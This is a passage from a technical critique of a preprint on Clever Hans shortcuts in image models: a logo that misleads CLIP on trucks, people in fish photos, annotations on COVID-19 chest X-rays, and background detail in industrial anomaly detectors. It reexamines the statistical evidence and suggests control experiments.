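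Pickups with the logo were misclassified as garbage trucks, not minivans, as one would expect if the classifier had learned to associate this kind of logo with garbage trucks. A drop in accuracy alone would be weaker evidence, because the logo may cover a useful part of the truck or make the picture look unlike anything in the training set. In either case, one would expect the additional mistakes to be scattered over the classes or to follow the classifier's existing confusions. Lapuschkin and colleagues got the same kind of result when they pasted a source tag onto a picture of a car and it was classified as a horse, but this experiment covers a whole test set and compares four models.

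The net loss of 18 pictures also understates how many predictions the logo changed. Accuracy stays the same when the classifier mistakes a moving van for a garbage truck instead of a trailer truck, and it rises when the logo helps the classifier recognise a real garbage truck. If one in eight of CLIP's 60 errors without the logo were "garbage truck" predictions (7 or 8 pictures), the logo would have added about 35 errors of this kind. That number is only a guess, because Kauffmann and colleagues break down the errors for the pictures with a logo but not for the originals.

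One thing missing from this experiment is a control picture the same size as the logo, such as a plain patch or some unrelated lettering. Without it, it is unclear whether CLIP's classifier responds to this particular logo or to any text in the corner. Both would be Clever Hans strategies, but responding to any text would cause problems in many more pictures.

The other is the reverse edit, erasing the logo from the garbage trucks that have it and counting how many the classifier then misses. This test is needed because Kauffmann and colleagues write that CLIP's high accuracy on the original pictures is partly the result of detecting the logo, which inserting logos into other trucks can't establish. Pruning the text features out of CLIP, which the group also tried, is a less direct test. The possible gain in accuracy is limited in any case, since garbage trucks make up only 50 of the 400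 pictures.

The effect is also moderate. CLIP's classifier labeled 43 of the 350 pictures of other kinds of trucks (12%) as garbage trucks. For most pictures, the truck features outweighed the logo.

### Would other text have fooled the other models?

SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the supervised baseline were stable with this logo, but that doesn't mean they are immune to text. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet, including a ResNet-50. They inserted random strings of seven Chinese, Latin, Hindi or numeric characters into 998 pictures and measured how well each of the thousand class scores separated the pictures with text from those without.

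The networks responded far more to Chinese characters than to the other scripts. Some of the most responsive classes, such as "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", had nothing to do with writing. In the GoogLeNet network, 285 of the thousand classes were sensitive to the characters. Latin text mostly raised the scores of classes like "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a valid clue. The networks probably became sensitive to Chinese characters because ImageNet contains pictures with Chinese watermarks, concentrated in certain classes, so training on labels rewards a network for detecting them.

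*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) introduced a test set of watermarked ImageNet pictures and found that this shortcut affects nearly every modern vision model. Bykov and colleagues cite its average drop of 10.6% for transparent Chinese watermarks, more than twice the drop that the logo caused in CLIP, though the two figures come from different tasks. If Kauffmann and colleagues had used Chinese characters and included "carton" among the classes, the supervised baseline might have looked much worse. Their result is evidence that only CLIP, of the four models, relied on this logo to sort trucks, not that only CLIP relies on text.

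In an experiment on chest X-rays, a CLIP-trained network was less vulnerable to misleading watermarks than an ordinary one. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) compared networks of the same design, some trained first with CLIP's method and some in the ordinary way, on X-rays with watermarks that matched the diagnosis. It measured AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The ordinary network scored 0.992 when the test watermarks matched the diagnosis and 0.012 when they contradicted it, so it relied almost entirely on the watermark. The CLIP-trained network also did worse with contradictory watermarks, but it often still gave the right answer.

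A more recent experiment agrees better with the truck result. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the embeddings of three fixed encoders: CLIP, SigLIP (which also learns from captions) and DINOv2 (which learns from images alone). They used ten ImageNet classes and added a text watermark for the class to the training pictures to make the classifiers sensitive to text. Misleading text then lowered accuracy with CLIP and SigLIP but not with DINOv2.

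The two experiments need not conflict. A network trained on watermarked pictures can learn to detect the watermarks, whatever its earlier training. But a classifier on a fixed encoder can use text only if the encoder already represents it strongly enough, which caption training seems to ensure. The truck experiment used a fixed encoder, as do most applications where labels are scarce.

### Selecting the fish pictures with people

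For the fish, Kauffmann and colleagues measured accuracy on the unedited test pictures in which their object detector, Faster R-CNN, had found a person. Because some species appear with people much more often than others, they reweighted the pictures so that a class with more than ten pictures of people counted as if it had ten. With sixteen classes, the subset has an effective size of at most 160.

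| Encoder | Original | With people | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised baseline | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The main text of the preprint compares the first two columns and attributes the drops for SimCLR and Barlow Twins to their reliance on people. The third column, which is only in the supplement, makes this explanation harder to accept. SimCLR did just as badly without people as with them, CLIP and the baseline did slightly worse without them, and only Barlow Twins did worse with them. Kauffmann and colleagues count a drop of three points or more as severe, and by that standard CLIP, SimCLR and the baseline all had severe drops on the pictures without people.

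For all four models, the original accuracy is higher than both of the others. It should be an average of the two, and so lie between them, because every picture either contains a detected person or does not. Only a change in the weights can produce this discrepancy, so the original column is not a fair point of comparison.

The weights can change accuracy considerably even when the classifier's answers stay the same. Suppose a classifier gets 36 of 40 pictures of coho with people right, and 6 of 10 pictures of lionfish with people. Its accuracy is 42 out of 50, or 84%. If the coho are weighted to count as only ten pictures, they contribute 9 correct answers and the lionfish 6, so accuracy falls to 15 out of 20, or 75%.

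The preprint does not say whether the pictures without people were reweighted too. If they were not, every model, including Barlow Twins, must have been more accurate on pictures with people than on the whole set before reweighting. Barlow Twins' accuracy on pictures with people would have been above 83.1%, and reweighting alone would have lowered it to 75.6%.

That would not refute the Clever Hans account. Reweighting is meant to remove the link between people and certain species, and a classifier that relies on this link should do worse without it. But accuracy would also fall if the species that rarely appear with people are harder to recognise when they do, perhaps because a goldfish is rarely pictured in someone's hand. The supervised baseline also lost accuracy, even though it hardly responded to people in its heatmaps.

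It is fairer to compare each encoder with the baseline within the same column, since the weights are then the same for both. Without people, Barlow Twins was 0.8 points behind the baseline, and with people it was 8.6 points behind. For SimCLR, the gap grew only from 3.5 to 5.6 points. CLIP went from 0.6 points ahead to 0.4 behind. So there is a sign that Barlow Twins does worse relative to the baseline when people are present, a faint one for SimCLR and almost none for CLIP.

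### How much could be chance?

With 160 pictures, an accuracy of around 80% has a standard error of about 3 points. Barlow Twins' accuracy dropped 7.5 points from the original, which is a little over two standard errors. SimCLR's dropped 3.6 points, about one standard error, which is well within the range of chance. Barlow Twins' results with and without people differ by 5.5 points. Because both results are uncertain, their difference has a larger standard error, and 5.5 points is less than one and a half times that error.

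Comparing two models on the same pictures is somewhat more precise. If only one of the two models, Barlow Twins or the baseline, was right on a fifth of the 160 pictures, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 3.5 points, and the 8.6-point gap would be about two and a half times that. But Barlow Twins was already 3.1 points behind on the full set, so part of the gap is not specific to pictures with people.

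These are all rough estimates. A class with 40 pictures of people counts as ten in the average but gives a steadier result than ten pictures would, so the true error may be smaller. Classes with only two or three such pictures increase it. One could calculate the error exactly from the class sizes and individual predictions, for instance by resampling the test pictures many times.

### Where the fish errors went

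As with the trucks, Kauffmann and colleagues examined the errors, this time on pictures with people. For SimCLR and Barlow Twins, more than 70% of these errors were fish that the classifier assigned to one of the six species that most often appear with people, such as coho, sturgeon and gar, compared with 55.4% for the supervised baseline. In their explanation, the fish features are weak, so the classifiers use the person as a clue and tend to put any fish with a person into one of the six classes.

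This is weaker evidence than the garbage truck errors. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the sixteen classes, 37.5% would fall into these six, but the baseline's share is already 55.4%. A plausible reason is that several of the six are long fish that anglers hold up for the camera, so a network that looks only at the fish could still mistake a sturgeon for a gar. The baseline's share is a rough estimate of how many such errors to expect without a strong reliance on people, and the other two exceed it by about 15 points.

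That excess is uncertain too. On 160 pictures, the baseline would make about 25 errors, SimCLR 34 and Barlow Twins 39, so a difference of 15 percentage points between two shares has a standard error of about 12 points. If the shares are based on the unweighted pictures, there are more errors, but the six species also supply more of the pictures, and mix-ups among similar fish count for more.

The share also combines two kinds of mistake. One is confusing two of the six classes, such as calling a sturgeon a gar. A person in the picture doesn't help to tell these two apart, because people are common in both classes. The other is the mistake that the explanation predicts, such as calling a puffer held by a diver a coho. Counting only the second kind, relative to the number of pictures from the other ten species, would be a much better test, as would doing the same count on pictures without people.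 If 70% of the SimCLR classifier's errors on pictures without people also fall in the six classes, people are not the reason.

Even then, the comparison would be between different photographs. A fish pictured with a person is usually out of the water, often partly covered by hands, and may take up less of the frame. Any of these could make it harder to identify. The detector also adds some noise, for example when only the angler's hands are visible. The logo test avoided these problems because each picture served as its own control. One could do the same for the fish by cutting the person out of coho pictures or pasting one into goldfish pictures.

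CLIP's heatmaps highlighted faces in the fish pictures as well as the logo on the trucks, but the effects on accuracy differed. The logo caused CLIP to misclassify 18 pictures, with the errors going in the predicted direction. On fish pictures with people, CLIP was slightly more accurate than on those without, and about as accurate as the baseline. Perhaps the faces raised the scores of many species by similar amounts, so the effect cancelled out, or perhaps CLIP's fish features were good enough to distinguish the species even though they contributed less to the score. The explanations correctly identified the one model of four that would fail on the trucks. They pointed to three models for the fish, but only Barlow Twins shows a drop in accuracy with people that is hard to explain by chance and reweighting alone.

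## Did reliance on text in chest X-rays explain false COVID-19 diagnoses?

Writing on chest X-rays is the suspected cause of false COVID-19 diagnoses made with PubMedCLIP, the radiology version of CLIP. Kauffmann and colleagues' truck experiment is convincing because they inserted the logo themselves, but they did nothing comparable with the X-rays.

To imitate the early months of the pandemic, when COVID-19 images were scarce, the group combined two public collections. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 2,597 images from a single hospital, all negative because they were collected between 1992 and 2015. A GitHub collection supplied 535 images of mixed origin, 342 positive and 193 negative. The group split the images by patient, so no patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

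| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, positive | 272 | 70 |
| GitHub, negative | 168 | 25 |
| NIH, negative | 2,552 | 45 |

A linear SVM trained on the PubMedCLIP embeddings had a class-balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on positive and negative images) of 88.6% on the whole test set and 75.2% on the GitHub images. Its false positive rate, the share of negative images it classified as positive, was 14% overall and 40% on the GitHub images. It made no mistakes on the NIH images.

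### Ten false positives

The 40% false positive rate on the 25 GitHub images amounts to ten images. Ten is also 14% of the 70 negatives in the whole test set, so every false positive came from GitHub. With so few images, the 95% interval for the GitHub rate runs from roughly 23% to 59%, and it would be wider if several of the images show the same patient. Zero errors in the 45 NIH images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

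The difference between the two sources is nevertheless real. If the source made no difference and the images were independent, the probability of all ten false positives falling among the 25 GitHub images would be less than one in 100,000.

A classifier that ignored the lungs and called every GitHub image positive would get all 70 positives and 45 of the 70 negatives right, for a balanced accuracy of 82.1%. The SVM's 88.6% is only 6.5 points higher. Kauffmann and colleagues warn that someone who doesn't know where the images came from could easily overlook the problem.

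On the GitHub images alone, the same crude rule would score 50%, so the SVM must also use something that varies within that collection. It classified about 91% of the GitHub positives as positive, compared with 40% of the negatives. The additional information could be signs of disease or, since the GitHub images come from many places, differences between those places.

### What the explanations highlighted

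For pairs of COVID-positive images, BiLRP attributed the similarity to text-like annotations that appeared in both images and have nothing to do with the disease. The preprint's supplement shows the same result for pairs from the other groups. The annotations that PubMedCLIP matched were much more uniform in the NIH images than in the GitHub images. These are selected pairs, like the truck and fish examples.

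The group checked the result with a t-SNE map of the embeddings. The images clustered more by source than by diagnosis, and the COVID-positive images overlapped considerably with the GitHub negatives. This fits the pattern of errors well, but it is little evidence that the model relied on text, because any consistent difference between the two collections would produce the same map.

The third piece of evidence, LRP heatmaps of the SVM itself, bears more directly on its decisions. Annotations contributed strongly to positive predictions, while annotations in the upper right corner of the image contributed to negative ones. The group showed heatmaps for selected images and an average for each subgroup, and the averages make it less likely that the pattern is due to which images were selected. However, the SVM classified all the individual examples correctly. Heatmaps of the ten false positives,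 which are the images that need explaining, would show whether annotations pushed each one over the threshold.

### From annotations to a false diagnosis

NIH images make up 94% of the negative training images, so the supplement proposes that the SVM learns to treat NIH-style annotations as evidence against COVID-19. On this account, a GitHub negative is less similar to the typical negative training image because it has different annotations or none in that corner. Since the SVM's decision is a weighted sum of similarities, the image gets less evidence for a negative classification, and the SVM often classifies it as positive by default.

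According to the main text, however, reliance on text makes GitHub's positive and negative images hard to separate. The two accounts are compatible but have different consequences. If the only problem is that GitHub images lack the NIH annotation, positives and negatives both score too high by a similar amount. The positives could still score higher than the negatives, and a stricter threshold would then remove many of the false positives while losing few true positives. If the two groups have the same annotations and the classifier uses little else, no threshold will help. Measuring how well the SVM ranks the GitHub images, regardless of the threshold, would distinguish between these cases, but the preprint reports accuracy and false positive rates at a single threshold.

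The training data also provide a simpler explanation for the false diagnoses. Kauffmann and colleagues weighted the classes to balance them, so each of the 272 positive images counted as much as ten negative ones. The 168 GitHub negatives then had only about 6% of the total weight of the GitHub images, and the rule "GitHub means COVID-19" would have had a balanced accuracy of 96.9% on the training set. Training an SVM on these data strongly favors any feature that separates the two collections, and false positives among the GitHub negatives are the errors one would expect. Text is one such feature, but the error pattern would be much the same if the SVM had used image contrast or patient position.

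### Is the text to blame?

Source, annotation style and image quality vary together in these data. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports that the GitHub collection takes its images from published figures and websites. Such images can differ from a hospital's own files in cropping, compression and contrast, as well as in the text written on them.

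They may also differ in what is wrong with the patient. The preprint's methods section does not list the illnesses of the patients in the 193 GitHub negatives. People tend to publish X-rays that show something abnormal, and if many of the GitHub negatives show other lung infections, some of the ten errors could be ordinary diagnostic mistakes that a doctor might also make.

Masking the text, or moving it from one image to another, and then rerunning the classifier would directly isolate the text's effect. The preprint reports no such test on the X-rays. It says that BiLRP explains the high false positive rate "a posteriori" (after the fact), which is fair. The discussion section goes further, claiming that the use cases show how these flaws can lead to "widespread misdiagnosis". Ten errors of uncertain cause in one simulated application are too little evidence for that claim.

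The X-ray experiment also lacked a supervised baseline, which the group had for trucks and fish, so it can't show that an encoder trained on labels would have done better. The group didn't report results for the original CLIP on the X-rays either. BIFOLD states that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP. That is plausible, since CLIP matched garbage trucks by a logo, but further training on captioned radiology images could have strengthened or weakened that reliance.

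### Swapping the markers

DeGrave and colleagues did edit the text when they studied other classifiers trained on images from the same two sources. They took the positive images from GitHub and the negative images from the NIH, as many early COVID-19 studies had done. The diagnosis could therefore be predicted perfectly from the source. This problem was less severe in the Berlin data, where some negatives also came from GitHub. Their main network was a DenseNet-121, trained first on ImageNet and then on the X-rays.

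Heatmaps often highlighted the laterality markers, the letters on an X-ray that show the patient's left or right side. These markers look different in the two collections. When the group swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image, the model's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image (a factor of about 280 in the odds) and rose by 13.85 for the negative one (a factor of about a million).

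As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have had the same effect. The figures come from a single pair of images, so they show that a marker can change the output greatly, but not how many diagnoses it changes.

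Shoulder position was another shortcut. Moving the shoulders of a COVID-negative patient to the top of the image, where they tend to be in the GitHub images, raised the log odds by 6.57. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches raised them more. The group also trained a generative network to make negative images look positive and vice versa. The network changed the markers and the edges of the image, but it also changed the lungs in ways that fit what radiologists know of the disease. The images therefore contain at least two usable shortcuts besides real signs of COVID-19, and PubMedCLIP's SVM may have used more than the one that is easiest to see in a heatmap.

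The DenseNet lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals in and around Valencia. The loss remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differences in how the hospitals defined the disease don't explain it. They also warn that good results at a new hospital would not prove that a model is sound, because some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, also work elsewhere.

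One of their side experiments closely resembles the Berlin set-up. They took a DenseNet-121 trained only on ImageNet's labels, kept it fixed, and trained a logistic regression, also a linear classifier, on its 1,024 output features. It generalised no better than the full network, so using a fixed encoder trained with labels did not prevent poor generalisation when the training data paired diagnosis with source. This is evidence against treating the COVID-19 case as a failure peculiar to unsupervised learning or blaming it mainly on the learning algorithm. PubMedCLIP may well represent text more strongly than a supervised encoder does, but the classifier uses text because of how the researchers put the data together.

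### Tests on other medical CLIP models

Later studies have looked for shortcuts in CLIP-style models for chest X-rays, mostly by comparing groups of patients. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six such models on pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray, so a model can identify many cases by detecting the tube. The models had no classifier trained for the task, so each compared the image with two phrases, one naming the disease and one stating that there were no findings.

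Five of the six models did better on images with drains than on images without. They scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on an adjusted version of AUPRC, a measure of how well a model ranks rare positive cases. But the two sets of images come from different patients, and those who need a drain may have a larger and more visible pneumothorax. A drain's link to disease is also easier to interpret than a marker's, because drains are used to treat pneumothorax, whereas markers are linked to COVID-19 only because of where the images came from.

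Embeddings can encode a feature even when a plot of them shows no clusters for it. In the same study, plots made with PCA, a simpler method than t-SNE for flattening embeddings, showed no clear grouping by sex, but a linear classifier predicted patients' sex from MedImageInsight's embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, had the same problem with markers as the Berlin group. They attached 17 linear classifiers to successive layers of MedCLIP's image encoder, a fixed ResNet-50, to see where in the network confidence rises. Earlier work with artificial shortcuts had found that diffuse shortcuts, such as noise across the whole image, raise confidence in early layers, while local ones, such as a coloured square, raise it in later layers.

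In a Spanish collection of images from two makes of scanner, pneumothorax was seven to eight times as common in the training images from one make as in those from the other. Confidence rose early, which suggests that the encoder had picked up scanner noise. But the images from one make also have an "R" in the corner. Pedersen and colleagues didn't mask the letter, and they concluded that they could not tell from their curves whether the shortcut was diffuse or local. The test set also had only four positive images from that scanner, so even a clear curve would have been weak evidence.

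*Dyslexify* (2025) tested the effect of text on another kind of medical image, photographs of skin lesions. Adding misleading text lowered a CLIP model's accuracy for melanoma by up to 22%. Because only the text changed, this shows that a medical CLIP model can depend on text. But the model matched images to written diagnoses, so words on the image could directly favor a wrong diagnosis. Letters and labels on an X-ray usually don't name a diagnosis, and an SVM trained on PubMedCLIP embeddings can use them only if they correlated with the diagnosis in its training data.

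Removing text from medical images is not especially hard. *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images* (2023) compared several ways of erasing writing and measurement marks from ultrasound scans, and found that simple methods, which detect the marks and fill in the gaps from the surrounding image, worked as well as deep networks or better. The text in the 25 GitHub negatives could be erased in the same way, with patches of equal size erased elsewhere in the image as a control. Even a test this small could be informative. If erasing the text corrected six of the ten false positives and caused no new ones, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance would be about 3%. Pasting an NIH-style annotation into the upper right corner would separately test the supplement's explanation. If that explanation is right, many of the false positives should become negative even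 though the rest of the image stays the same.

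## Did irrelevant image detail make anomaly detectors miss defects?

An anomaly detector gives each image an anomaly score, which measures how far the image departs from normal training examples, and the user flags every image whose score is above a threshold. BiLRP explains the similarity of two embeddings, so the Berlin group instead used LRP with rules designed for distances, which trace one image's anomaly score back to its pixels. The evidence on anomaly detectors is therefore separate from the evidence on the encoders SimCLR, Barlow Twins and CLIP.

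The group studied anomaly detectors four years before the encoders. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) explained the scores of three common types. A kernel density model scores an image by its pixel-by-pixel distance to the normal training images. An autoencoder, trained only on normal images, compresses an image and rebuilds it. Its score is the squared difference between the two. A deep one-class model measures distance in the feature space of a network trained for another task.

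The detectors were tested on two image collections. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits altered in various ways, such as with an added dotted line. MVTec AD contains photographs of fifteen kinds of products and materials, such as bottles, zippers and wood. Its training images show no defects, while its test images include both good and defective items.

### Comparing the explanation with the defect

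For every defective image, MVTec AD has a mask that marks the pixels of the defect. Kauffmann and colleagues used the masks to compute a Clever Hans score:

$$\text{Clever Hans score} = \text{AUROC} - \text{cosine similarity of heatmap and mask}.$$

AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the X-ray studies, and here it shows how well a detector ranks defective images above good ones. With AUROC and overlap both in percent, a score near 100 means that the detector ranks the images well but its heatmap hardly overlaps with the defects. The table shows the MVTec AD category with the highest score for each detector. The overlap can be calculated from the AUROC and the score.

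| Detector | Category | AUROC | Overlap with defect | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |

Scores were lower on MNIST-C, where the highest was 59.7, for the deep one-class model on digits with stripes.

The heatmaps show that the detectors responded mainly to details other than the defects. One bottle, photographed from above, had a large contamination in the centre, but the autoencoder's score came from very fine details around the outside. For a piece of wood with small holes, the kernel density model responded mostly to the grain's stripes. The deep one-class model's score for an open zipper came mainly from the edge where the fabric met the white background.

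The examples are more convincing than the score, which can be high even when a detector does nothing wrong. If a detector ranks all images correctly but its heatmap is spread evenly over only a quarter of the defect mask, with nothing outside it, the cosine similarity is √(1/4), or 50%, and the Clever Hans score is 50. A detector that ranks images poorly can also get a high score. The kernel density model's third-highest score was 53.7, for zippers, where its AUROC was only 61.4. Its heatmaps overlapped with the defects by less than 8%, but its ranking was not far above the 50% expected by chance, so it had little success for irrelevant image detail to explain.

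### Is the structure of the model to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these failures come from how the detectors work, not from the data. Their best case is the kernel density model, for which they derive the failure mathematically. Its anomaly score is

$$o(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma} \log \sum_j \exp\bigl(-\gamma \|x - x_j\|^2\bigr),$$

where the $x_j$ are the normal training images and $\gamma$ determines how strongly the closest ones dominate. The formula is a soft minimum: with a large $\gamma$, only the nearest training image matters. However, an image is a point in a space with many thousands of dimensions, where distances between random points tend to be almost equal. If no training image is much closer than the rest, the soft minimum behaves like an average, and the score becomes approximately

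$$o(x) \approx \|x - \bar{x}\|^2 + \text{constant},$$

with $\bar{x}$ the mean of the training images. The mean of many wooden boards is a fairly smooth brown surface, so the grain of every new board counts as a departure from normal. The approximation needs the differences between distances to be small compared with $1/\gamma$, so it depends on the setting of $\gamma$ as well as on the number of dimensions.

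The arguments for the other two detectors are less formal. An autoencoder can reconstruct some defects more easily than fine normal details, so those defects add less to the anomaly score than the details do. This seems to have happened with the bottle. A deep one-class model uses features from a network that learned to ignore many variations, some of which may be defects.

The detectors had the same training data but failed in different categories, which supports the structural explanation. But Kauffmann and colleagues did not vary the data, for example by training on ten times as many boards, and the data clearly matter to some extent. Wood grain contributes to the kernel density score because it differs from board to board. If every board had the same grain, it would add nothing to the distance.

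The grain appears on good and defective boards alike, whereas the source tag in the horse photographs helped the classifier to be right. If the grain adds about 90 to every board's score and a hole adds 10, a heatmap attributes 90% of a defective board's score to the grain, but the hole puts that board above the good ones. An irrelevant feature can therefore make up most of an anomaly score without being the reason for a correct ranking. It still affects the threshold, which has to lie between 90 and 100, and anything that changes how the grain looks would make that threshold wrong. The group's later experiment created almost exactly this situation.

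### Splitting a distance into pixels and frequencies

In the later preprint, Kauffmann and colleagues examined a detector they call D2Neighbors. It scores an image $x$ by its soft-minimum squared distance to the normal images $u_j$. This is the same formula as the 2020 kernel density model, apart from a constant. They set $\gamma$ so that the weight in the soft minimum was spread, on average, over the equivalent of a quarter of the training images, or 15 neighbours for toothbrushes, which have 60 training images.

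The explanation first divides the anomaly score among the training images, giving the closest ones the largest shares. It then divides each distance among pixels, which is easy because a squared distance is already a sum over pixels. One such heatmap showed that D2Neighbors responded mostly to the defects, but also to the background.

To find out what in the background mattered, the group also divided the distance among frequencies. The discrete cosine transform writes an image as a sum of wave patterns $v_k$, from broad gradients (low frequencies) to fine checkerboards (high frequencies). These patterns are orthogonal and have length one, so transforming an image and transforming it back changes nothing. With $\delta = x - u_j$ for the difference between two images, this gives

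$$\|\delta\|^2 = \sum_k \sum_i \delta_i \,[v_k]_i \,\langle v_k, \delta \rangle.$$

Each term belongs to one pixel $i$ and one frequency $k$. Summing the terms over frequencies gives the pixel's ordinary share, $\delta_i^2$, and summing them over pixels gives the frequency's share, $\langle v_k, \delta \rangle^2$.

For an image of only two pixels there are two patterns, an even one, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and an alternating one, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. If the image differs from a training image by 3 in the first pixel and 1 in the second, the squared distance is 10 and splits as follows:

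| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low frequency** | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| **High frequency** | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| **Total** | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The totals are never negative, although single entries can be. Unlike the BiLRP explanations of real encoders, this split of each distance is exact, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, so there is less reason to doubt that it describes the calculation correctly.

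The irrelevant contributions came mostly from high frequencies. Their sources included the rim of the bottle, the lettering on the capsule, specks on the pill, stripes in the wood and the individual bristles of the toothbrush. According to the supplement, most of the signal from the true defects was in the middle frequencies, and the low frequencies also contained irrelevant patterns.

### Changing how the images are resized

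Kauffmann and colleagues predicted from this finding that a change affecting only fine detail should harm the detector, and they tested this by changing the resizing method. MVTec AD photographs are 700 to 1,024 pixels wide, and D2Neighbors works on images of 224 by 224 pixels. The original method, nearest-neighbour resizing, keeps one pixel and discards those around it. In the largest photographs, it keeps about one pixel in 21, which leaves a grainy image. The new method includes antialiasing, which averages neighbouring pixels first and gives a smoother and generally better image. They trained the detectors on images resized with the original method and tested them on both versions.

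They measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are defective) and recall (the share of defective images that the detector flags). The table also shows results for PatchCore, a more advanced detector, and for two variants of D2Neighbors. The ordinary D2Neighbors sums squared pixel differences (ℓ2), while the variants sum absolute differences (ℓ1) or their fourth powers (ℓ4).

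| Detector | F1, old resizing | F1, new resizing | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors (ℓ2) | 0.92 | 0.80 | Wood, 0.93 to 0.67 |
| D2Neighbors (ℓ1) | 0.93 | 0.74 | Capsule, 0.91 to 0.45 |
| D2Neighbors (ℓ4) | 0.91 | 0.83 | Wood, 0.93 to 0.78; toothbrush, 0.90 to 0.75 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | Toothbrush, 0.89 to 0.64 |

The share of defective images that ordinary D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. With 60 defective pieces of wood in the test set, an F1 of 0.67 means it missed between 20 and 30 of them, compared with at most 8 before. The ℓ1 version caught only 32 to 38 of the 109 defective capsules.

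The detector failed in the way predicted before the test, which is better evidence than a heatmap alone. However, the averages cover only five of the fifteen categories (bottle, capsule, pill, toothbrush and wood), chosen because D2Neighbors reached an F1 above about 0.9 on their original images. Selecting them this way makes sense when looking for right answers with wrong reasons, but it means the results do not describe industrial inspection in general. In 2020, the kernel density model had an AUROC below 50 on four of the categories left out, so nobody would have used a pixel-distance detector there anyway.

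It would also have helped to test a second kind of perturbation, such as brightening each image slightly, which changes mainly the low frequencies. If that had hurt the detector's performance as much as the resizing did, the detector would be sensitive to any change rather than to high frequencies in particular.

### A threshold that no longer fits

A fall in F1 does not necessarily mean that the detector has become worse at telling good items from bad ones. Kauffmann and colleagues write that antialiasing lowered the anomaly score of every image. Antialiasing can bring a new image closer to the training images even though they were resized without it. Suppose that nearest-neighbour resizing leaves unrelated, equally strong random noise in the new image and the training image, with a squared size of $E$ in each. The noise then adds about $2E$ to the squared distance between them. Antialiasing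 removes the noise from the new image but not from the stored training image, so the contribution falls to $E$.

In this made-up example the threshold is 10 and the change lowers every anomaly score by 4:

| Item | Score, old resizing | Score, new resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Good item A | 7 | 3 |
| Good item B | 8 | 4 |
| Scratch | 11 | 7 |
| Dent | 12 | 8 |
| Large stain | 20 | 16 |

With the old method, the detector flags exactly the three defective items and F1 is 1. With the new method, it flags only the stain and F1 falls to 0.5. The ranking has not changed, so AUROC is 100% in both columns. Lowering the threshold to 5 would bring F1 back to 1.

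For the resizing test, the preprint reports F1 but neither AUROC nor F1 with a readjusted threshold, so it is unclear how much of the drop in F1 comes from a threshold that no longer fits. The false alarm rate would have given a clue, because lower scores should also mean fewer good items above the threshold, but the preprint reports only the rate of missed defects.

Missing defects is a real failure for a factory even if the detector still ranks defective items as more anomalous than good ones, but that failure would be much easier to fix. An operator could run a set of good items through the new software and reset the threshold, or resize the stored training images with the new method, since D2Neighbors has no network to retrain. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) gives two conditions for trusting such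 a threshold: the good images used for calibration must represent future good images, and the scoring procedure must stay fixed. Changing the resizing method breaks the second condition. According to the study, 150 good images are too few to guarantee a false alarm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. The toothbrush category has only 60 for training.

Setting thresholds is difficult even when nothing changes. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (2025) lists threshold setting and robustness to real changes in the images among the practical problems that research has not yet sufficiently addressed.

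### Better than flagging everything?

An F1 of 0.92 sounds impressive, but F1 depends on how many of the test images are defective. Flagging every image gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the defective share $p$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

In a factory where 1% of items are defective, this would be 0.02. The same useless rule scores very well on MVTec AD because its test sets consist mostly of defective items. The counts in the table come from *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), and the last column shows the AUROC of the 2020 kernel density model.

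| Category | Defective / all test images | F1, flagging everything | F1, D2Neighbors (old / new resizing) | AUROC, 2020 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 63 / 83 | 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 83.3 |
| Capsule | 109 / 132 | 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.73 | 56.2 |
| Pill | 141 / 167 | 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 69.1 |
| Toothbrush | 30 / 42 | 0.83 | 0.93 / 0.85 | 93.3 |
| Wood | 60 / 79 | 0.86 | 0.93 / 0.67 | 94.7 |

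For capsules and pills, D2Neighbors did little or no better than flagging everything. The 2020 results were similar, with an AUROC of 56.2 for capsules, which is close to chance, and a poor 69.1 for pills. The comparison is not exact because the two studies chose $\gamma$ differently and may have prepared the images differently, but they used the same formulas. In both studies, the detector could distinguish good from defective bottles, toothbrushes and wood.

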